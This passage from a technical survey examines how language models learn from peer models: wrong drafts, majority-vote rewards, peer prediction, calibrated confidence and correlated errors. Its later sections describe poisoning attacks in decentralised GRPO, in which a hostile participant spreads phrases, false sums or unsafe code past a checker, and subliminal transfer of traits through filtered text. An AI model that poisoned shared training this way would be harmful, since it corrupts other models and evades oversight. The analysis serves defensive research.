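A weaker model can also be useful without being right. Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, trained Mathstral-7B with a variant of GRPO on about 8,800 MATH problems. Each prompt also contained a draft solution from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model with more training in mathematics, and a warning that the draft might contain errors. The learner wrote its own answer, which a checker marked, and trained only on that answer. Training did not use the drafter's probabilities, and the test prompts contained no drafts.

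Deng varied whether the draft was correct and whether it belonged to the problem in the prompt. Mathstral-7B scored 54.2% on MATH-500 before training.

| Draft in the training prompt | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8 |
| Correct, same problem | Peaked at 57.2, then fell to about 36 |
| Correct, different problem | 69.0 |
| Wrong, same problem | 70.4 |
| Wrong, different problem | 72.0 |

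A correct draft for the same problem taught the learner to copy the answer, which doesn't help when there is no draft. Deng argues that a wrong draft for the same problem encourages the learner to edit it slightly instead of starting again. A wrong draft for another problem offers neither shortcut, so the learner has to reason for itself. This explanation is plausible, but every draft in the comparison came from the same small model, so any distracting text might work as well.

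The gain over training without drafts is only 1.2 points, although it persisted at all five late checkpoints. Deng reports larger gains on AIME 2025 and 2026, measured as the chance of at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts. Training with mismatched wrong drafts raised this chance from the untrained model's 58.4% to 72.6% on the 2025 problems, and from 62.7% to 71.7% on the 2026 problems. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1024}$, or about 64%. Deng also examined 239 answers that the checker had accepted and found that 96.7% rested on wrong reasoning. The AIME scores are therefore weak evidence that the learner gained new abilities.

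Wrong drafts seem to help only as part of the training conditions. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) reports that when a stronger model reviews a weaker model's draft before answering the same problem, the draft's content adds little to what the stronger model can do alone. When the weaker model reviewed the stronger model's draft, a good enough draft did help.

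## Agreement between models when there is no answer key

Most of the methods for learning from peers described so far rely on a checker. Many questions have none, but a learner can still compare its answer with those of other models and treat agreement as a sign that it is right. Agreement is a stronger sign when the models make different mistakes.

### Co-training

The idea is older than language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified university web pages using a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They used two "views" of each page, the words on it and the words in the links that point to it, and assumed that either would be enough with plenty of labelled data. They trained one classifier on each view, and each then labelled new pages for the other, passing on the labels it was most confident in. For example, if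 a link says "my advisor", the link classifier marks the linked page as probably a faculty member's, and the page classifier learns which words such pages contain.

Their guarantee needs the two views, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to be independent once the label $\ell$ is known:

$$\Pr(x_1 \mid x_2, \ell) = \Pr(x_1 \mid \ell).$$

Among faculty pages, the wording of the link must carry no information about the wording of the page. The link classifier's mistakes then act as random noise in the page classifier's training labels, which can average out over enough examples. Blum and Mitchell prove that, if the classifiers can learn from randomly mislabelled data, unlabelled examples alone can raise any weak starting predictor to any desired accuracy. They add that a result this strong is a reason to doubt the condition. If the two views are identical, neither classifier can give the other new information.

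The same condition lets a trainer estimate error without labels, as Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester showed in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*. In the simplest case, two classifiers answer yes or no and make independent errors at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, both at most one half. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

$$d = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1) = e_1 + e_2(1-2e_1) \ge e_1.$$

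If two classifiers make independent errors and are each right more than half the time, neither error rate can exceed the rate at which they disagree. Two such classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time would disagree on 18% of examples. If they made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the bound would wrongly put their error at zero. Agreement also can't distinguish a pair that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong, so the trainer still needs a few labelled examples. Dasgupta and colleagues allow classifiers to abstain, which justifies passing on only confident labels, but they describe the independence condition as "at best only approximately true in practice".

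*Beyond the Golden Teacher* (2026) applies the idea to a language model and a graph network, which uses the links between items. Each model gives the other only the labels it is most certain of, a few in early rounds and more later. The language model's certainty is the probability of the least probable token in its answer, so a single improbable token lowers it, whereas an average could hide that token.

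### Three models that are each right 70% of the time

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$ of questions and exactly two are right on $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 44.1\%$, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always make errors on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as any one of them.

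| How the errors overlap | Majority right | Unanimous | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% | 37.0% | 92.7% |
| Fully shared on half the questions, independent on the rest | 74.2% | 68.5% | 76.1% |
| Fully shared | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Each pair fails together on a separate 15% of questions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 100% |

The last column matters most to a trainer who keeps only unanimous answers. If they wrongly assume that the models' errors are independent, they will think these answers are 92.7% reliable, when they may be right only 70% of the time. The bottom row shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the individual models. Each model is still right 70% of the time, but on 45% of questions two wrong models outvote the right one.

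When a question has more than two possible answers, independent mistakes tend to differ, so agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct. Samples from a single teacher, like those in the consensus test of Stein and colleagues, are the most likely to share mistakes because they come from the same parameters.

### Rewarding agreement with a vote

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, use a vote as the reward for reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCCF (Reinforcement Learning from Coevolutionary Collective Feedback), trains four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. For each question:

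1. Each model writes 16 answers.
2. The method computes each model's self-consistency, the share of its answers that match its most common one.
3. All 64 answers vote, and each vote counts in proportion to its model's self-consistency.
4. The winning answer becomes the answer key. Each model trains with GRPO on its own 16 answers, with a reward of 1 for matching the key and 0 otherwise.

A consistent model casts more votes for its most common answer, and each of those votes also counts for more, so its influence grows with the square of its consistency. Suppose one model answers 729 to the traffic-light problem all 16 times, while the other three each answer 540 in 8 attempts and spread the rest across other answers. An unweighted vote favours 540 by 24 to 16. With weights, 540 gets $3 \times 8 \times 0.5 = 12$ and 729 wins with 16.

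Yuan and colleagues justify the weights by reporting that each model's self-consistency on MATH-500 correlates with its accuracy at 0.89 to 0.99. The correlation shows that a model is more often right where it is consistent, but it doesn't show which of two models is right when they disagree. In a direct test, which is better evidence, weighting the vote during training raised each model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

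They trained on 700 MATH problems without the answers. The table compares RLCCF with TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning), in which one model uses the most common of its own 64 answers to each problem as the answer key.

| Model | Untrained | TTRL | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 40.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 38.48 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.80 |
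| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.51 |
| Vote of all four | 48.70 | 48.06 | 50.90 |

RLCCF gained 5.3 points per model on average, but TTRL gained 4.5 without any other model's help. The last row is a stronger argument for using several models, since the vote of the four improved more under RLCCF than under the methods that train each model alone, where it improved only slightly or got worse. Even that gain rests on few problems, with three more right answers out of 83 on the AMC competition set.

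Training on a common key also makes the models more alike. Yuan and colleagues show a question on which separately trained models settled on different answers and the vote failed, while the RLCCF models converged on the right one. But each step towards a common answer makes the models less independent, and the next vote relies on their independence. The voted keys kept getting more accurate over three passes through the data, so any harm from this hadn't outweighed the gains by then.

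### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, replace the vote with a final answer that one model writes after reading the others'. Their method, PST, works as follows:

1. It puts the models in a random order, which changes with each pass through the data.
2. The first model answers question $x$. Each later model sees the question and all the earlier answers before it writes its own. The last answer, $y_N$, serves as the group's answer.
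3. Each earlier model $i$ computes how much its own answer $y_i$ raises the probability it gives to the group's answer:

$$r_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x).$$

4. The model trains on its own answer, with the loss multiplied by $\alpha_i = 1/(1 + e^{r_i/3})$.
5. The last model trains on $y_N$ at full weight.

The score $r_i$ is the pointwise mutual information between the model's answer and the group's. If $r_i$ is 6, the group's answer is about 400 times more probable once the model has seen its own answer, and the weight is 0.12. If seeing its own answer makes no difference, the weight is 0.5. Feng and colleagues reason that a model whose answer already fits the group's needs less correction.

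Step 4 trains the model on its own answers and gives the largest weights to those that predict the group's answer least, which makes those answers more probable. If a model trains on its own samples with equal weights, nothing changes on average, by the same identity that lets GRPO subtract a baseline, so only the differences between weights have an effect. The formula therefore doesn't explain the gains. They more plausibly come from step 5, where the model learns from an answer it wrote with the others' work in view, provided the training prompt leaves that work out.

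The table gives accuracy averaged over Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the majority-vote baseline, the models train on a randomly chosen response that reached the most common answer.

| Problem set | Untrained | Training on own answers | Training on majority-vote answers | PST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| MATH-500, whole-number answers | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
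| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

PST gained 2.2 to 4.3 points, while majority-vote training gained almost nothing. The vote gave poor labels because the three models were so unequal. On the MATH problems, the vote was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 32.6% for Qwen alone. PST's lead for individual models is often within one standard deviation between runs (1 to 3 points). Feng and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, without labels, and left testing on unseen questions to future work.

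Their theory assumes that the group's answer is better than any member's. The strength of the group's signal, $v$, grows at a rate proportional to $(1-v)$ times the accuracy of the best model, so it keeps rising toward 1. The models follow this signal, so the theory predicts perfect accuracy for any group in which one model is ever right. In the experiments, the gains levelled off within five passes through the data. The equations contain no term for mistakes that the models share.

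### Peer prediction

Peer prediction comes from economics, where it rewards people for honest reports that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of participant $t$'s answer before and after reading participant $s$'s answer. Participant $s$ earns

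$$S_s = \sum_t \sum_j \bigl[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\bigr],$$

where the sums run over all participants $t$ and all experts $j$. This is PST's mutual information again, but a separate model computes it, and the learner trains towards high-scoring answers. For each question, the method takes the answers with the highest and lowest scores and uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer of a pair more probable relative to the worse one. The experts can earn a score too, which is highest on average when they report their true estimates.

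Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false and each participant independently believes the right thing 80% of the time. Two honest participants agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. With natural logarithms, a participant scores $\log(0.68/0.5) = 0.31$ for an answer that matches the other's and $\log(0.32/0.5) = -0.45$ for one that doesn't. On average, an honest participant scores 0.07, one that always answers "true" scores −0.07, and one that states the opposite of its belief scores −0.21.

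The general theorem assumes that participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Under that assumption, honest answers and honest estimates form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains on average by being the only one to deviate. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. The theorem doesn't cover collusion among participants.

The guarantee does not assume that errors are independent. The shared beliefs can describe any pattern of answers, including one in which every participant has the same misconception. If the participants in the example always believed the same thing, right or wrong, an honest answer would earn $\log(1/0.5) = 0.69$, ten times as much as before. The guarantee still holds when errors are correlated because it concerns honesty, and a model can honestly report a mistaken belief.

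Shared beliefs are unrealistic for models trained on different data. Qiu and colleagues therefore prove a version in which beliefs vary, provided they all come from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody gains more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

$$16\,k\,\log(k + a/\delta), \qquad \text{where } k = (I_0+L_0)/\epsilon.$$

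Here $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, $L_0$ limits how far beliefs differ, $a$ is the number of possible answers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $I_0 + L_0 = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, four possible answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, far fewer than the formula requires, so it has to be judged by its results and not by the guarantee.

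For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers scored by peer prediction, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The same training barely changed an ordinary Llama model, so it seems to have restored abilities the model already had without adding new ones.

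Larger experts made the scores worse. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right, for participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
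| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert depends heavily on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot, while a strong expert can predict the other answers unaided. This explains why the signal fades with size but not why it turns negative. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also differed by subject, at 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

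### A judge's confidence as a weight

COSE (Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution), by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, doesn't use a second model. One model invents a question, rates its quality, answers it and judges the answer. The method estimates the model's confidence in each rating or judgement by averaging $1 - H/\log|V|$ over its tokens, where $H$ is the entropy and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The update for an answer gets the weight

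$$w = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0.1,\ v\,c_V\,c_J)\bigr),$$

where $v$ is the question's quality rating, $c_V$ the confidence in that rating and $c_J$ the confidence in the judgement. A question rated 0.78 with confidences of 0.91 and 0.94 gives a weight of 0.67.

In one of their illustrations, the judge has a confidence of 0.31 and wrongly leans towards accepting an answer, and this low confidence cuts the weight to its minimum of 0.1. Confidence that low must be rare, because ordinary uncertainty barely lowers this measure, as with the gate that Chen and colleagues used in distillation. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge would average 0.31 only if its uncertainty at every token matched a choice among some 3,700 equally likely tokens. In practice, the quality rating probably changes the weight more than the confidence does.

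Removing the weights lowered Qwen3-0.6B's average mathematics score from 79.6 to 69.3 and Llama-3.2-3B's from 81.4 to 68.9. These effects are large if they are real, but some of the main results are hard to believe. Qwen3-0.6B went from 30% to 82.7% on the GPQA science questions, while the larger Qwen2.5-3B started and finished at 34.7%. Part of the gains may come from something other than better reasoning, such as a change in how the models format answers.

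### Do different models make different mistakes?

Yuan and colleagues describe each model's answers as scattered around the truth plus a bias of its own. They assume that the biases are independent and average zero, because the models come from different vendors and have different architectures and training data. The average bias of $N$ models then shrinks as $N$ grows. If each pair of biases instead has correlation $c$ and each bias has variance $b$, the variance of the average is

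$$b\left(\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)c\right),$$

which never falls below $cb$. With four models, the typical size of the bias halves if $c$ is 0 but shrinks by only 21% if $c$ is 0.5.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by comparing the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%.

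Using models from different developers helped only a little. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while the rate rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of that larger increase may come from the questions, since accurate models mostly fail questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, but the cause makes no difference to a trainer without a key.

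Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, make errors independently, and pick wrong options at random, 94% of the answers they agree on are right. That figure falls to 90% if they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, and to 80% if they also always miss the same questions.

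The problem persists in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models also resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same provider. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro, not with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

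Majority voting is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help. But the models' average accuracy was 0.746, and 15 independent models with that average would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. Shared errors removed more than half of the gain that independence would have brought. A few of these errors came from the questions themselves, such as one that relied on a document the models never saw.

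Measuring how differently two models write may be a better way to choose partner models than looking at who made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models by compressing the texts of each pair together. The less space this saves, after correcting for the characters the models use, the more different the pair. Across ten separate sets of tests, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, a drop of 48%. Differences in the meaning of the texts showed no such trend. The relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for ability and meaning, and even the most different pairs shared errors more often than chance would predict.

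### When most of the group is wrong

Suppose three of RLCCF's four models leave out the condition that no lane may be empty and answer 729 every time, while the fourth answers 540 in 12 of its 16 attempts and 729 in the rest. The vote selects 729 as the answer key. All of the first three models' attempts get the same reward, so those models don't change. In the fourth model's group, each 729 gets an advantage of +1.73 and each 540 gets −0.58, so training pushes the only model that was mostly right toward the wrong answer.

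PST does less damage here because of the odd weighting in step 4. An answer of 729 matches the group's answer and gets a small weight, while 540 gets a larger one. But any model that writes 729 in the last position trains on it at full weight.

Peer prediction would probably favour 729, because the three matching answers predict one another. A full explanation of 540 might also score well, since it starts from 729 and so helps the expert predict the other answers. Qiu and colleagues argue more generally that a participant who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. COSE uses the same model as solver and judge. If the model overlooks the condition both times, it approves 729 with low entropy, and the update gets close to the full weight that the question's rating allows.

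Co-training is safer to the extent that its classifiers use different information, such as a page and the links to it. Four language models reading the same problem lack that protection. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of models on questions with known answers before relying on one to evaluate the other. A trainer can also use such questions to check how often models are right when they agree. If 180 of 200 agreed answers are right, the estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, provided the 200 questions resemble the ones in training.

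## What a miscalibrated or hostile sampler does to training

A sampler that reports its token probabilities accurately can still mislead a learner, because its confidence may be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. The harm depends on whether that confidence is too high everywhere or highest where the sampler is wrong.

### Overconfident samplers and reversed ones

A trainer without a checker can weight answers by the sampler's confidence, but this signal is weaker when the sampler is overconfident on all its answers. If a sampler is right 70% of the time, with confidence 0.96 when right and 0.90 when wrong, weighting raises the accuracy of the weighted answers by only 1.3 points. Rescaling the confidences can fix this. If a sampler is most confident when it is wrong, the covariance between confidence and correctness is negative, so weighting lowers accuracy, and no rescaling that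 keeps the order of the answers can help.

A sampler is more likely to be reversed on one kind of question than on all of them. Suppose that on 90% of questions a sampler is right 70% of the time, with confidence 0.8 when right and 0.5 when wrong. The other 10% are tricky, and on those it is right only 20% of the time, with confidence 0.5 when right and 0.9 when wrong. Weighting by confidence then raises accuracy over all questions from 65% to 71.3%, but lowers accuracy on the tricky ones from 20% to 12.2%. This sampler would pass a test that pools all the questions, even though it misleads the learner on the tricky ones, where the learner probably needs help.

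HACPO, F-TIS and GRAFT give an overconfident peer less weight, but in distillation an overconfident teacher has more influence on the student.

### Two models that confirm each other's mistake

Confidence weighting can also feed on itself. Suppose two models train on each other's answers to the problem of the six cars, with no checker. Model A gives the wrong answer, 729, a probability of 0.70, and model B gives it 0.45. Each gives the rest to 540. They pool their answers and weight each one by its author's probability for it, and both models train until their probabilities match the weighted shares. An answer with probability $p$ turns up with frequency $p$ and then gets weight $p$, so the share of 729 becomes

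$$\frac{0.70^2 + 0.45^2}{0.70^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.30^2 + 0.55^2} = 0.64.$$

From then on the models agree, and each round squares the odds of 729, raising its probability to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.99. Model B, which initially preferred the right answer, is nearly certain of the wrong one after four rounds. Without the weights, both models would have settled at the average, 0.575.

Real training moves only part of the way in each round, which slows the loop but doesn't change its direction. The loop amplifies whichever answer starts ahead. That would usually be the right one if the models' errors were independent, but correlated errors make a shared mistake much more likely to start ahead. Once the loop has run, checking for agreement or consistency no longer helps, because both models give 729 nearly every time. A checker stops the loop by giving 729 no reward, regardless of the models' confidence.

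### Scoring rules that make exaggeration unprofitable

One remedy is to train models to state calibrated confidence. This takes a reward that a model can't increase by exaggerating, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The quadratic rule pays

$$S = 1 - (Z - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected payment is

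$$1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$. A linear rule, $1 - |Z - c|$, looks similar but isn't proper. The table gives the expected payments for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Quadratic rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the linear rule, the best policy is to claim certainty. The logarithmic rule is proper, like the quadratic rule, but penalizes confident mistakes much more. A right answer stated with confidence $c$ scores $\log c$, and a wrong one scores $\log(1-c)$. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence therefore loses 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the quadratic rule.

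Both rules need $Z$, so a model can learn from them only on questions that someone can grade. A model can also exploit both rules. Under the quadratic rule, for example, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets the maximum reward, so the reward must be used to train only the stated confidence, not the answer.

### Models that pass their confidence on

MASCAL, the method in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, uses both the quadratic and logarithmic rules. The first model in a chain answers its question and then writes a short analysis of how reliable the answer is. MASCAL reads the confidence from the model's scores for two tokens that stand for high and low. The quadratic rule rewards only the analysis, which closes the loophole, and the logarithmic rule adjusts the confidence directly. A second model then receives the report with its confidence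 attached.

The experiments used copies of Qwen3-8B in four set-ups. In a handoff, the first model answers part of a question by searching documents, and the second then answers the whole question. In fusion, two models report on the same part. In the two review set-ups, the second model checks a complete answer, in logic or in mathematics. The last two columns show the results when the researchers hid the confidence from the trained second model or replaced it with a random number.

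| Set-up | Trained without confidence | MASCAL | Confidence hidden | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 47.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Fusion | 54.8 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Review, logic | 73.9 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| Review, mathematics | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

Passing on calibrated confidence helped in all four cases. In the mathematics review, hiding the confidence number lowered performance by 1.3 points, while replacing it with a random number lowered performance by 5.6. The second model had learned to rely on the number and could not detect that it had become random.

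MASCAL also argues that an uncalibrated signal is worse than none, because fusion accuracy fell to 51.8% when only the second model was trained without the logarithmic rule. But the reports that model received were still calibrated, so the drop must have some other cause, and the random numbers are better evidence for the claim.

The closest evidence to a measured feedback loop comes from longer chains, though these ran at test time and no model was learning from another. Without confidence reports, the average squared gap between the final confidence and correctness was 0.45 in the basic handoff, 0.52 with two handoffs and 0.67 with three. MASCAL's developers attribute the rise to errors that build up along the chain. That may be part of it, but accuracy also fell from 47% to 32% and then 17%. A model that is always certain has a squared gap equal to its error rate, so harder questions alone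 would raise the gap. MASCAL kept the gap at 0.19 and 0.17 in the longer chains. But with three handoffs it was right only 20% of the time, and a system that always reported 20% confidence would have had a gap of 0.16.

A shared reward can train models to express confidence honestly without a scoring rule. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called collaborative self-play. One copy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 receives a question and asks two other copies for help. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. Each helper marks its answer as firm or as a hedge, and the first copy chooses between them. The group earns one reward, the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search, and the model trains on the conversations that scored best. The first copy usually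 follows a firm answer over a hedged one (80% of the time even before training), so a guess marked as firm can lose the group its reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues worked out when this incentive is enough, using a simplified game with two helpers. Each either searches and answers firmly or guesses and hedges. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the helpers' chances of being right after a search, with $\alpha_1$ the higher, let $\beta$ be the chance for a guess, and let $\delta$ be the cost of a search. Leaving ties aside, the only stable outcome is for the better searcher to answer firmly and the other to hedge if

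$$\alpha_1 > \beta + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad (\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 + 2\delta \ \text{ or } \ \alpha_2 < \beta + \delta).$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.02$, chances of 0.8 and 0.3 meet the condition, but chances of 0.80 and 0.79 don't. In the second case, it is equally stable for the worse helper to answer firmly, so a firm answer no longer identifies the better one. The method therefore needs helpers that know different things, such as one that searches Wikipedia and one that searches PubMed.

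After training, Eisenstein and colleagues tested the model alone. On biomedical questions with Wikipedia search available, it searched 18% of the time instead of 97%, and its score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.42 to 0.54. Its hedging tracked accuracy much better than before, and nearly as well as that of a model trained directly on whether its answers were right. In another run, the copy that asked could see which helper had sent each answer. It could then learn which helper was reliable on each topic without using the hedges, and calibration became clearly worse.

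All of this relies on the helpers wanting the group to succeed. A sampler with a different aim has no reason to hedge.

### What a hostile sampler controls

An adversarial sampler can interfere at several points in the update. With a cap $C$ on the importance ratio, the learner computes

$$E_{x\sim q}\,E_{y\sim\nu}\left[\min\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat\mu(y)},\,C\right)\hat A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

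Here $q$ is the mix of prompts the sampler answers, $\nu$ is how often it actually submits each answer, $\hat\mu$ is the probability it reports, and $\hat A$ is the advantage. Without the cap, this equals the learner's own gradient if $q$ matches the learner's mix of prompts, $\nu$ equals $\hat\mu$ and covers every answer the learner could give, and the rewards are correct. A hostile sampler can break each of these conditions.

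| The sampler controls | Condition that fails | What a cap still limits | What a checker still limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of its answers | Answers occur as often as the reported probabilities imply | The size of each push | Wrong final answers earn nothing |
| The reported probabilities | The reported probability is the one it used | How far a false report can inflate a weight | Wrong final answers still earn nothing |
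| The prompts | Prompts follow the learner's own mix | Nothing | Wrong answers, but not a lopsided choice of right ones |
| The reward | Rewards are correct | The size of the push, not its direction | Everything it can mark, if the learner runs it |

A hostile sampler's most basic power is its control over the text. If it picks its answers instead of drawing them at random, no probability it reports can accurately describe how it chose them. False reports are easier to contain. Suppose a sampler writes a token that it gave a probability of 0.8 and the learner gives 0.4, so the true ratio is 0.5. If it reports 0.1 instead, the ratio becomes 4, and a cap of 2 halves that. In GRAFT, the method of Jang and colleagues, the gate's weight never exceeds 1, so a false report can get an answer admitted but can't magnify it. SGT, LUFFY and AIPO don't use the sampler's probabilities, so false reports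 can't influence training at all. These methods still aren't safe, because the sampler controls the text, and Liu, Luo and colleagues don't claim that AIPO withstands a hostile collaborator.

If a sampler answers only the prompts that suit it, the learner follows the correct gradient for the wrong mix of problems. This is easy to overlook because each update can be exact. A trainer can prevent the skew by assigning the prompts.

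Control over the reward is the most dangerous kind of control a sampler can have, and the easiest to remove where a checker exists. GRAFT's learner uses advantages that the peer computed, which is fine between two models in the same laboratory. Jang and colleagues regraded saved answers before reusing them, and anyone training with samplers run by strangers would need to do the same. Regrading isn't possible without an answer key. Where models vote on the key, as in RLCCF, every sampler controls part of the reward, and a sampler that always gives the same answer controls the largest part.

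### Attacks on shared GRPO training

*Hail to the Thief* tested hostile participants in decentralised GRPO, in which separate computers answer prompts and exchange the answers as text. Each participant ran its own checker, so the attackers controlled only their answers and sometimes their prompts. The standard test used four models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one of them hostile.

The attacks reached success rates of up to 100% within 50 iterations of training, where success means that the honest models showed the unwanted behaviour in their own answers. One of the four classes of attack spread an irrelevant phrase to almost all answers within 40 iterations. Another made honest models write a false sum about 90% of the time, a third put unsafe code into just over half of their programs, and the fourth more than doubled the length of their answers. The attacks also worked when the hostile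 participant had no access to the answer key.

The attackers' answers got past the checker because it looked only at the format and the final result, so the unwanted text was rewarded too. Attackers who chose their own prompts and wrote every answer to them succeeded almost as often when they supplied a smaller share of the data. When all participants answered the same prompts, attacks failed at very low shares. The two tests used different classes of attack, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that letting a sampler choose its prompts is dangerous.

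The study tried two defences:

- A probability check asks whether each token is among the 50 that the learner finds most likely at that point. It is cheap, but it only works if all participants run the same model. It stopped the phrase and the unsafe code but not the false sum or the long answers.
- A judge, a separate model with 14 billion parameters, reads every answer and cancels the reward if it finds something malicious. It stopped the phrase and the unsafe code as well. The false sum spread until about iteration 50, and then the honest models unlearned it.

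The needlessly long answers got past both because their content was correct. A length limit is the obvious remedy, but it has to be set for each task.

These defences would be weaker in use than in the tests, since none of the attackers tried to get around them. The judge accepted only 1.5% and 3.8% of the poisoned answers in two tests, but it also accepted only 74.75% of honest, high-quality solutions, a loss that success rates don't measure. Without written reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest solutions but also 86% of the poisoned answers in one of the tests. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest solutions and 37% of the same poisoned set.

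### Traits that pass through harmless text

A judge that reads every word can still miss harmful text that looks harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes any continuation containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student that never saw the instruction trains on the rest and becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

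Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if teacher and student begin with the same parameters, a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any text also moves it towards the teacher in general. The trait therefore doesn't need to appear in the text. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

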